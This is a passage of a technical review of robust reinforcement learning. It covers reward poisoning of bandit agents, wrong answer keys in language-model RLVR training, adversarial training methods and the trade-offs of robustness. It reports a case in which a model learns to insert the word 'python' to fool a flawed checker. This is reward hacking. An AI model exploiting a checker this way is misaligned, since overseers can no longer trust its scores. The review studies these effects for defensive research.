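The first test was a simple problem in which the agent chooses 500 times among five options whose average rewards it doesn't know. The attacker could alter the reward on 40% of the steps, within a limit on the total shift across the five options. The table shows the *regret*, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option, so lower is better. Thompson sampling is a standard method with no defence against poisoning, while crUCB discards the highest and lowest rewards it has recorded for each option.

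| Algorithm | No attack | Random shifts | Attack trained against that algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| crUCB | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Under a trained attack, AT-DPT had less than half the regret of DPT. Its regret was 24.2 against the attacker trained to defeat it and at most 29.8 against attackers trained on the other algorithms. Random shifts harmed it more than its own attacker did, so 24.2 is not its worst case, and under those shifts it did slightly worse than every other method in the table.

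The protection also depended on the type of attacker. The regret of an AT-DPT model trained against non-adaptive attackers rose from 22.8 to 88.1 when it faced an adaptive attacker, which uses the agent's past choices to decide how to alter the next reward. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret to 37.1. In a small grid world with two goals, where each model faced an attack trained against it, AT-DPT earned a reward of 242 and DPT earned 144. Without an attack, DPT earned 307 and AT-DPT earned 267.

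AT-DPT must be given the best action for each task during training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of those actions with the second-best ones, its regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. They see language-model agents as a prime example of the threat, because text from outside tools can poison the agents' context.

### Language models with wrong answer keys

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, and each one earns 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), turns these rewards into *advantages*:

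advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12 but the answer key says 15. If 4 of 16 answers are 15, each of those gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every other answer, including every 12, gets about −0.58. If no answer is 15, all 16 get an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label *active* if the model can produce the answer it rewards, and *inactive* if it cannot.

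Zhu and Kang tested how much wrong labels matter. An earlier study had reported large gains from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical language model, on labels taken from its own answers, all supposedly wrong. Zhu and Kang found that many of these labels were right and removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. They then trained the same model with GRPO on clean labels, wrong labels and mixtures of the two, and tested it on competition mathematics.

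With every label wrong, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than with clean labels, and no better than when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. With half the labels wrong, five algorithms meant to improve on GRPO scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. None beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same noisy data by more than 2 points on every benchmark.

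Training rewards averaged 149% higher with wrong labels than with clean ones, because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give. An engineer who looked only at the reward curve would therefore have preferred the worse run.

Real labelling errors did similar harm. Zhu and Kang trained five larger models on the 600 BIRD examples, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original labels.

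### Why other studies find more tolerance

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from experiments on writing code. They reversed the test results for a whole group of answers to the same problem with probability p. The final reward of Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of the clean result up to p = 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then fell substantially at 40%. These estimates are considerably uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% noise that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

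Reversing all the rewards in a group reverses the sign of every advantage, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At p = 20%, it is 60% as large and still has the correct sign. Plesner and colleagues also redrew the noise each time the model returned to a problem, so later visits could offset a reversal, whereas a wrong answer key biases training in the same direction on every visit.

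*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that tolerance of noisy labels also depends on what a model learned in earlier training. Qwen models could still learn from noisy labels in mathematics and science, subjects that training had covered well. Qwen on graph problems and Llama on mathematics did worse once half or more of the labels were wrong. Yet Llama's training rewards were similar at every noise level, which suggests that it was memorizing the wrong labels. The findings differ from Zhu and Kang's partly because Rahman and colleagues measure whether a model improves on its starting point, and a model can do that while performing much worse than it would have with clean labels.

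Work by Yang, Zhu and colleagues most directly challenges the claim that better algorithms do not help. Their method replaces a label with the model's own most common answer if that answer becomes more frequent over time and stays the same from one round to the next. With half the labels wrong and inactive, the method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.1 to 44.9, about what ordinary GRPO achieved with 10% wrong labels. For active labels, the average gain across noise levels was 3.9 points. Unlike the algorithms that Zhu and Kang tested, this method changes the labels.

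Relying on the model's most common answer is also risky. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that used majority votes as its only labels. Reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

For random checking errors, a single number predicts the direction of learning:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

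If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The difference, J, is 0.7. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), noise mainly slows learning when J is above zero and reverses it when J is negative. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses known error rates to correct the training updates. Zhu and Kang tried one of these corrections with the true share of wrong labels, but it did not help. An average error rate doesn't show which questions have the wrong answer key.

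Reward errors do the most damage when the model can cause them. In an arithmetic experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not do this damage, because the word then earned too little extra reward for the model to learn to use it. The checker's overall error rate before training would not have predicted either result well, because it depends on how often the untrained model happens to use the word.

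The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct over half of one popular benchmark's problems from partial text, so some reported gains may reflect memorization.

Gupta and Joshi found that, for wrong reference answers, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's study. Occasional access to a correct checker is of limited help against errors that the model can trigger. In the arithmetic experiments, preventing collapse required a correct checker on every second training step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

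## Does disturbing an agent on purpose in training protect it later?

Disturbing an agent on purpose during training often protects it later, mostly against disturbances like the ones it trained with, but the protection depends heavily on the method. The simplest method, attacking the agent's observations while an ordinary algorithm trains it, can leave the agent unable to do its task at all.

To make an agent robust at testing time, some designers train it in disturbed conditions, such as altered physics, unexpected pushes or false observations, so that it can learn which actions still earn reward. Others train it in undisturbed conditions and add a penalty to the training loss when a small change to an observation would greatly change the agent's action.

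### Early experiments with attacks during training

In 2017, Behzadan and Munir found that attacks during training could make an agent more robust. Once their agents had almost finished learning Breakout or Pong, an attacker altered each frame with probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1, using FGSM to change each pixel by at most 0.004.

At probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the agents' scores fell steadily and then recovered. At 0.8 and 1, they did not recover before the experiment ended. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the replay buffer delays recovery, because an agent cannot adapt until the buffer holds enough altered frames for its random samples to represent the attack. Agents that explored by sometimes choosing a random action lost less of their score than those that explored through noise in the network's parameters, but took longer to recover.

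The recovered agents played almost as well on clean frames as the original agent. They also did better than an agent trained without attacks when the attacker altered every frame, but this test used the same single-step attack as the training.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of training with about the same perturbation budget, but tested the agents with stronger attacks. They attacked half of the training frames in four Atari games, and half or all of the training steps of PPO agents controlling simulated robots. Each cell in the table gives the average return first without disturbance, then under the strongest attack tested.

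| Task | Ordinary training | Half of training attacked | All of training attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → −21 | 10 → −21 | – |
| Freeway | 34 → 0 | 25 → 0 | – |
| BankHeist | 1,308 → 56 | 1,126 → 9 | – |
| RoadRunner | 45,534 → 0 | 22,944 → 14 | – |
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 6 → 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | −113 → −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 141 → 113 |

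The Atari agents gained no useful protection, and the robots barely learned to move. Results were less extreme with DDPG, an actor-critic method whose policy outputs one action instead of a probability distribution. A DDPG agent that trained on Hopper under constant attack earned 973 without disturbance but only 24 under attack, while a normally trained agent earned 606 under attack.

Even the earlier success was modest. Zhang and colleagues report that Behzadan and Munir's method raised the return in Pong under attack from −21 to −5, out of a maximum of 21.

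### Why attacks can stop an agent from learning

The technique comes from image classification, where designers add altered pictures to the training set. An altered picture of a cat still has the label "cat", so a classifier can learn from it even if it does badly at first. A reinforcement learning agent has no such label and has to discover good actions by trying them. Wang and Liu (2025) point out in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* that an agent disabled by an attack may never earn a reward, which leaves it with nothing to learn from.

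An agent's failures also narrow the data it learns from, whereas a classifier's mistakes do not change which pictures it sees next. A robot that falls after ten steps collects only ten steps of experience per attempt, all from near the starting position, so it never practises walking.

The Walker2d results show that an attack can do far more harm during training than it does to a finished policy. Zhang and colleagues trained agents under the older attack, which is based on the agent's own value estimates. This attack reduced the return of a Walker2d agent trained without attacks by less than 1%, but agents attacked throughout training never learned to walk.

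The attack was also poorly suited to its purpose because it searched for observations that resembled bad states, such as being about to fall. An observation harms a trained policy when it makes the policy choose the wrong action in the agent's *true* state, which an observation resembling a bad state may not do. The agents therefore had to learn from confusing observations that did little to prepare them for the stronger attacks in the test.

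Training is also difficult because the attack changes whenever the policy does. Old transitions in a replay buffer contain false observations aimed at an earlier policy, so an agent may learn to resist attacks that no longer threaten it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures broadly to the differences between reinforcement learning and supervised learning, so it is unclear how much each cause contributes.

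These explanations fit the recoveries in 2017. The agents could already play when the attacks began, and at the lower attack probabilities most of their frames were clean, so they kept earning rewards while they adapted.

### Varying the physics

Domain randomization disturbs training without an attacker. The agent trains in many slightly different versions of a simulator. If ξ stands for physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength, and p is a distribution that the designers choose, the objective is

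max over π of E over ξ ∼ p of [J(π, ξ)]

where J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π under the physics ξ. The training loop adds one step to ordinary training:

1. Draw ξ from p at the start of an episode.
2. Run the policy until the episode ends, keeping ξ fixed.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or SAC, then return to the first step.

The draws do not depend on the policy's weaknesses, so many episodes remain easy enough for the agent to earn rewards. But the agent maximizes its average return, to which rare conditions contribute little.

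Suppose the designers of the left-or-right agent vary the sensor's error rate evenly between 0 and 40%. The average error is 20%, so following the sensor earns 0.6 on average and stopping earns 0.5. The agent learns to follow. When the error rate is 40%, though, following earns only 0.2. A designer who cared most about the worst case would want the agent to stop, which is the kind of policy a robust MDP asks for:

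max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

Here 𝒫 is the set of transition models the designer considers possible.

Domain randomization also depends on choosing a good range. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust algorithms, randomizes the gravity, body shape and motor strength of walking robots by up to 10% in either direction, so an agent trained this way never experiences a motor that has lost 40% of its strength.

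### Training against a learned adversary

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) replaces the random draws with an adversary that learns where to push. At each step, the agent chooses an action aₜ and the adversary applies a force fₜ of limited size. The two play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

max over π, min over ν of E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, fₜ)], with ‖fₜ‖ ≤ F

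Training alternates between the two sides:

1. Freeze the adversary ν and train the agent π to increase the return.
2. Freeze the agent and train the adversary to reduce the return.
3. Repeat until training ends.

The adversary concentrates training on the agent's current weaknesses, but it can also be too strong for an agent that has just started learning. On Hopper, Chen and colleagues let it push the robot's foot with up to 5 newtons from the start. On a maze task and a car-racing task, their PPO version introduced the adversary only after the first 40,000 to 50,000 steps, set its force to zero a quarter of the time, and gave the agent twice as many blocks of updates. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) note in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* that RARL produces robust policies in experiments but has no theoretical guarantee.

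Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) applies the same idea to false observations. It comes from the 2021 paper *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. The adversary ν chooses false observations from the permitted set B(s), as in the SA-MDP. If J(ν, π) is the agent's expected return, the two objectives are

adversary: min over ν of J(ν, π), with π frozen

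agent: max over π of J(ν, π), with ν frozen

A round of training has four steps:

1. Run the frozen agent with the current adversary and record what happens.
2. Update the adversary to lower the agent's return over the whole episode.
3. Freeze the adversary and run the agent under its attacks.
4. Update the agent, then begin the next round.

Training an adversary against a frozen policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Training the agent against the adversary is harder because the agent's observations no longer identify the true state. A variant called ATLA-SA therefore gives the agent a history of 100 steps, which lets it infer that a perturbation is persistent. ATLA-SA also penalizes large changes in action.

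Unlike FGSM, this adversary plans ahead, and the agent learns to plan for it. Nakanishi and colleagues explain why that matters with an agent that must cross a valley by either a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but in fog the agent should take the wide one. Learning to steer steadily isn't enough to make that choice, because the agent also has to learn how serious a steering error would be on each bridge.

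ATLA needs a lot of data because the agent and its adversary both learn by interacting with the environment, which roughly doubles the number of steps. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, ATLA trains for about 5 million steps and ordinary PPO for 2 million.

### Penalizing large changes of action

The second route leaves the training observations clean. Zhang and colleagues developed it from their limit on how much an attack can cost, which becomes smaller when the policy responds similarly to neighbouring observations. Their training loss has the form

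ordinary loss + κ × Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where D measures how far the policy's response changes when the observation is ŝ instead of s. The sum runs over the states in the training data, and κ sets the weight of the penalty.

PPO usually draws each action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a covariance matrix Σ. If Σ is the same in every state, the penalty for one state is

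½ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Suppose a car steers by k times its distance from the centre of the lane, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in its steering, and an adversary can shift the observed distance by 0.05. With k = 4, the shift changes the steering by 0.2 and the penalty is ½ × (0.2/0.1)² = 2. With k = 1, it changes the steering by 0.05 and the penalty is 0.125. The penalty favours gentler steering, which also corrects real drift more slowly, so a κ that is too large could make the car safe from false readings but poor at staying in its lane.

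For DDPG, which outputs a definite action, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two actions:

Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

For DQN, a change in the Q-values matters only if a different action becomes the best one. Writing a\* for the best action at the true state, the penalty is

Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

The inner term is positive if some permitted observation would make the agent switch to another action. Once a\* leads by at least the small margin c for every permitted observation, the penalty reaches its floor of −c and no longer affects training.

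The DQN version, SA-DQN, trained for 6 million steps as follows:

1. Train normally for the first 1.5 million steps.
2. After that, take a batch of clean states and search the permitted observations around each one for the most harmful.
3. Add the penalty to the ordinary loss and update the network.
4. Repeat while increasing ε from zero to its target over 4 million steps, then hold it there for the last 500,000.

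So the agent has time to learn the task before the penalty takes effect, and its experience never contains a false observation. The search can use PGD or a similar method that adds random noise to the gradient steps. PPO needs this noise because its penalty has its minimum, zero, at the true observation. The gradient there is also zero, so an ordinary gradient search starting at that point would never move away from it.

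These searches may miss the worst observation. *Convex relaxation* is slower, but it calculates an upper limit on how far the network's output could move. If a\* still has the highest output at this limit, the action is *certified*, meaning it is proven that no permitted observation can change it.

The next table gives the returns of agents trained with the penalty. Training used convex relaxation for the Atari games and the noisy gradient search for the robots.

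| Task | No disturbance → attack | Certified actions |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 → 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 → 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 → 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 → 44,732 | 47.5% |
| Hopper | 3,523 → 1,403 | – |
| Walker2d | 4,912 → 2,468 | – |
| Humanoid | 6,624 → 6,074 | – |

The attacks that had ruined the ordinary Atari agents now had almost no effect. The robots improved as well, though under attack Hopper still lost 60% of its return and Walker2d lost half. Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of PPO agent at least 15 times and found a consistent improvement.

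The certificates apply only to the frames that occurred in the test games. A different start could lead to frames where the proof fails. In RoadRunner, more than half of the actions had no certificate, but the attack did no harm, so an uncertified action is not necessarily vulnerable.

The penalty reduces how much an attack can change each action, but it does not account for which changes would do harm later, as in the bridge example. Nakanishi and colleagues report that agents trained this way were not robust enough against stronger attackers, which learn to lower the return over a whole episode. This weakness led to ATLA.

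RORL, an offline method, extends the penalty to the Q-values. In simplified form, it adds two terms to SAC's losses:

policy term: λ₁ × max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

value term: λ₂ × max over ŝ in B(s) of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a)]²

λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions.
2. Sample observations near each recorded state and find those where the policy and the Q-values change most.
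3. Add the two terms to the losses.
4. Lower the Q-values of nearby states where ten separately trained value networks disagree, then update.

The last step makes the agent cautious about situations that the dataset does not cover.

### Teaching the agent to cope before fine-tuning it

Wang and Liu designed Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT) for agents that stop earning rewards when attacked. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game in which a single policy controls two characters who make soup and deliver it. The observations stay accurate, but the attacker changes the kitchen before the game starts, with up to three changes such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The objective is

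max over π of min over ŝ₀ of ρ(π, ŝ₀), with D(s₀, ŝ₀) ≤ 3

where ρ is the expected return, s₀ is the normal kitchen, ŝ₀ is the altered one and D counts the changes between them.

BAT starts with an agent that can already play, and improves it in three steps:

1. Use the policy's gradients to estimate which objects would most reduce the probability of its usual actions. Keep the five most harmful kitchens and add five random ones.
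2. Train the policy by supervised learning to act as before in the normal kitchen, and roughly as before in the altered ones.
3. Continue with reinforcement learning for 8 million steps in a mixture of normal and altered kitchens.

The second step, the "boost", should let the agent score in altered kitchens often enough to learn from the rewards, but it does not make the policy robust on its own. The targets for the altered kitchens are soft so that the agent does not learn to ignore the new objects.

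Wang and Liu compared BAT with further ordinary training, with training in the same mixture of kitchens but without the supervised step, and with RADIAL, a method designed to resist small changes to every input. The table gives scores averaged over the game's six kitchen layouts.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further ordinary training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
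| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Mixture of kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

More training in a normal kitchen gave almost no protection, and even random changes reduced the score by 88%. RADIAL did little better, because it prepares an agent for tiny changes to all of its inputs, and an onion on a counter changes a few of them by a large amount.

Most of BAT's advantage under attack seems to come from the variety of kitchens used in training. Training in the mixture of kitchens raised the average score under attack from 18 to 129, while BAT raised it to 164. The mixture beat BAT under attack in two of the six layouts, but BAT did better in the normal kitchen in every layout, so it is still the stronger method overall. BAT's agents lost about 60% of their score under attack, and Wang and Liu have not yet tested the method in a three-dimensional or real environment.

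### An adversary that needs no extra experience

Nakanishi and colleagues designed virtual alternative training (VALT) to reduce the data ATLA needs by removing the adversary's separate training. ATLA's adversary learns from the behaviour of a frozen agent, which suits PPO but not off-policy algorithms such as SAC, because they reuse old transitions while the policy keeps changing.

The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. For a fixed agent policy, Nakanishi and colleagues prove that the same is true of their long-term values:

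V_adversary(s) = −V_agent(s)

where V_agent is the agent's value under the worst attack. An accurate estimate of the agent's values therefore contains what the adversary needs to know, so the adversary does not have to learn values of its own. They call this *symmetric policy evaluation*.

VALT also replaces the strict search for the worst observation with a softer objective. Leaving out SAC's bonus for randomness, it is

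min over ν of J(ν, π) + α D(ν ‖ p)

Here p is a reference distribution, such as equal probability for every permitted observation, and D measures how far the adversary departs from it. If D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best adversary has a simple form:

ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) exp(−Q(s, π(ŝ)) / α)

The adversary favours observations that lead to actions with low Q-values in the true state. Suppose one observation leads to an action worth 10 and another to an action worth 8. With α = 1, the adversary shows the more harmful observation 88% of the time. With α = 10, it does so 55% of the time, which is close to random noise. By adjusting α, the designer can choose a disturbance between ordinary noise and the worst case.

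A training loop based on this idea has four steps:

1. Let the agent act in the environment and store the transitions.
2. Draw stored states and use the agent's Q-values to work out which nearby observations would harm the current policy.
3. Update the Q-values as if the adversary had shown those observations.
4. Update the policy against the same virtual attacks.

The loop recalculates the attacks at every update, so the experience stays useful as the policy changes. VALT needs only the agent's own environment steps, half as many as alternating training uses. Nakanishi and colleagues report that two algorithms based on VALT were robust and sample-efficient.

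VALT relies on good value estimates. Zhang and colleagues warn that an attack guided by badly learned Q-values fails, and a virtual adversary guided by such values could leave the agent untrained against the observations that matter most.

### Comparing 20 algorithms

Most of these methods were first shown to work on different tasks and against different disturbances. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues released a comparison, under common conditions, of six standard algorithms and 14 robust ones, including domain randomization, RARL, ATLA and RORL. They trained each algorithm five times, froze the policies and tested them in 220 disturbed settings, half for online methods and half for offline ones. The tasks included walking, manipulation, navigation and driving.

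Scores run from 0 to 100, and two reference returns set the ends of the scale for each task, often those of a random policy and an expert. The settings fall into four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10% and the harshest by 40%.

The robust methods scored higher on average at every level. Their lead over the standard algorithms shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the harshest, while both groups' scores fell. Domain randomization on the walking robots used a range of 10%, so its training covered only the mildest level. That may explain part of the decline, but not the results of methods that do not randomize physics.

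Some robust methods build on stronger standard algorithms than others, so part of the lead has nothing to do with robustness. Chen and colleagues therefore also compared each method with its own base algorithm where possible. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Type of method | Gain over its own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the observations or learning rule (such as ATLA) | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
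| Online, changes the environment (domain randomization and RARL) | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changes the learning rule | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, changes or adds data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, trains on a learned model of the environment | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

The last row shows that the size of the gain depends on the comparison. These methods beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points, but they beat IQL, the algorithm they all build on, by only 2.5, with an interval that includes zero. An engineer who already uses IQL should expect a gain closer to 2.5 points.

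Online methods gained more over their base algorithms than offline methods did. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets contain too few examples of the disturbed conditions, and that cautious offline updates may limit the gains. This agrees with the earlier finding that altering recorded actions does not show an agent what a weak motor would do. The evidence is limited because some online and offline tasks differed, and two of the three offline rows rest on a single method. Other offline methods, including RORL, had no matching base algorithm.

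Training time also complicates the online results. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, but the PPO agents they were compared with trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues used ATLA's official settings, which its inventors had also used to compare it with PPO. Even so, part of ATLA's gain may come from the longer training.

Results from the 220 settings provide little evidence about sensor errors, because none of the settings disturbs the observations. Eight alter the agent's actions in a maze, and the rest change the physics. ATLA and RORL target false observations, so these settings tested them on disturbances they were not designed for.

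A second set of tests on Hopper, a simulated robot, disturbed its observations, actions and physics, and delayed its actions. Domain randomization did best when the physics changed, and ATLA-SA did best when the observations changed, as their designers intended. But ATLA-SA also did best when the actions were wrong, and domain randomization did best when they were delayed. Among the offline methods, the best one depended on the disturbance. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's stated target does not reliably predict its strengths. The rankings could change on another robot, so a designer choosing between these methods would need to test them on the robot they will control.

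## What does robustness gained in training cost?

Robust training can lower an agent's clean performance or make it too cautious. It can also protect against one disturbance while leaving the agent more exposed to another, and it usually takes more computation. These drawbacks vary widely in size between tasks and methods. In two recent studies of tool-using language models, agents trained with noise even scored slightly higher on clean tasks.

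### Lower clean performance

A robust policy keeps a safety margin, which lowers its reward even when nothing is wrong. For example, if the can robot's gauge can be off by 0.05, the robot has to recharge at any reading below 0.35, instead of 0.30, to be sure of going home in time. If the gauge is in fact accurate, the robot makes a needless trip whenever its charge is between 0.30 and 0.35.

Compared with ordinary training, the penalty that Zhang and colleagues added lowered clean return on the Atari games Freeway (by 12%), BankHeist (6%) and RoadRunner (2%). But it raised clean return by 6% to 26% on their three simulated robots. Ordinary training may not have found the best policy for those robots, in which case favouring smooth behaviour could have helped find a better one. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) also reports better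 resistance to attacks on an agent's actions, with no loss of clean performance and no need for more data.

Clean performance can also fall because the disturbance interferes with learning, which can reduce robustness too. In *The Indoor-Training Effect* (2024), agents trained without noise in the transitions sometimes did better in a noisy test environment than agents trained in that same environment. This happened across several algorithms. Glossop and colleagues had earlier found the same effect with noisy observations in a pole-balancing task.

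### Over-cautious policies

A designer who optimizes only for the worst case will give up any amount of ordinary return to improve it even slightly. The left-or-right agent that always stops is a mild example. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives a more extreme example in a grid world with one rewarding goal and several squares that end the episode with a penalty. Robust value iteration, a standard way to solve a robust MDP, plans for the worst transitions in a permitted set. When that set is large, the resulting agent avoids the path to the goal altogether.

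The paper's remedy is to limit the adversary during training. For a given state and action, let Q_clean be the best return available without an attack, and Q_worst the best return available under the strongest permitted attack. An attack is *α-reward-preserving* if a policy adapted to it could still earn at least

Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must keep a return of 68 achievable. The agent may earn much less than that at first, but there is always a policy it could learn that earns 68.

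The choice of α also determines how cautious the agent becomes. If each attack uses its full allowance, the agent prefers a safer route when

gain in worst-case return > α/(1 − α) × loss of clean return

Suppose the safer route lowers clean return by 10 points. With α = 0.6, the agent takes it only if the worst case improves by more than 15 points. With α = 0.3, an improvement of 4.3 points is enough, and with α = 0, any improvement is enough. In the grid world, an agent trained with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

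For deep reinforcement learning, the method trains extra networks to estimate the return after an attack of each size. At every step, the adversary compares 40 sizes and finds the largest one that stays within the limit. It then draws the actual size at random, exceeding that limit about 1% of the time. The adversary therefore attacks an agent weakly on a narrow bridge and strongly on open ground.

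In the experiments, a SAC agent trained on HalfCheetah for 20 million steps without attacks, then for 30 million steps with attacks on its observations. When agents trained against attacks of one fixed size, their robustness did not carry over well to much weaker or stronger attacks. Drawing the attack size uniformly at random gave broader protection. Reward-preserving training with α = 0.6 did better than both methods at every attack strength in the main comparison, and also without an attack.

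With other types of attack, agents trained for a particular attack strength sometimes did slightly better at that strength, but worse under stronger attacks or none. The evidence comes from one simulated robot, with three random seeds per setting, and the deep version has not yet been tested against attacks on the dynamics.

### Learning how strong the penalty should be

Methods that penalize large changes of action have a related problem. The designer has to choose the penalty's weight, λ, and usually keeps it fixed throughout training. In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proposed letting the algorithm adjust λ. The designer instead chooses η, the share of return that the agent may lose under attack:

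maximize J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π_worst) ≤ η |J(π)|

J(π) is the clean return and J(π_worst) is the return under the worst attack. Calculating the exact loss is too hard, so the algorithm uses an upper limit C, estimated from the training data. After each round of training, it updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (C − permitted loss))

The penalty grows while the estimated loss is too large and shrinks once the agent meets the requirement. C builds on Zhang and colleagues' limit on the damage an attack can do. Andam and colleagues correct the constant in that limit, which raises it from about 19,800 to 20,000 when γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1.

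They trained PPO agents with fixed and learned weights for 2 million steps each. In the table, "SA" is Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and RADIAL is the method that did poorly in Overcooked's altered kitchens. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under three families of learned attack.

| Robot | SA, fixed weight | SA, learned weight | RADIAL + SA, fixed weight | RADIAL + SA, learned weight |
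|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 → 3,796 | 4,983 → 4,802 | 5,272 → 4,614 | 5,903 → 3,728 |
| Hopper | 3,555 → 1,129 | 2,276 → 1,074 | 2,877 → 1,054 | 2,617 → 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 → 401 | 5,763 → 3,866 | 4,588 → 3,977 | 5,585 → 4,644 |

Learning the weight of the SA penalty reduced clean return by 6% on Walker2d but raised the return under attack almost tenfold. It raised both returns on HalfCheetah and lowered both on Hopper. Some of the apparent loss of clean return from robustness training therefore comes from a badly chosen weight. A trade-off remains on Hopper, where the most robust agent in the table had a clean return 26% below the best.

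The trade-off is clearer with WocaR-RL, which trains an agent to prefer actions with good worst-case values. On HalfCheetah, the agent's return was 5,666 without an attack and −89 under the worst one. Adding the SA penalty reduced the return without an attack to 4,786 but raised the return under attack to 4,397.

The chosen tolerance does not guarantee the result, partly because the algorithm leaves some terms out of its estimate. Agents with the learned SA weight lost 33% under attack on Walker2d, where the tolerance was 10%, and 4% on HalfCheetah, where it was 50%. A stricter tolerance can also make the result worse. With the learned version of RADIAL + SA on HalfCheetah, tightening it from 20% to 10% cut the return under one attack from 4,680 to 888. Andam and colleagues report one selected agent for each method and robot, and some returns varied greatly between episodes, so the smaller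 differences in the table may not replicate.

### Protection against the wrong disturbance

Training against one kind of disturbance can make an agent more vulnerable to another. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested this on Atari games by comparing ordinary double DQN with two methods that train agents to resist small changes to each pixel, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. Double DQN is a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation of Q-values, and SA-DDQN is a version of Zhang and colleagues' SA-DQN.

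Korkmaz altered the brightness and contrast of the frames, blurred them, rotated them, shifted them, changed their perspective or added compression artefacts. None of these changes requires access to the policy. The measure of harm was

impact = (clean score − disturbed score) ÷ (clean score − minimum score)

so 0 means no loss and 1 means a total collapse. All results come from ten runs.

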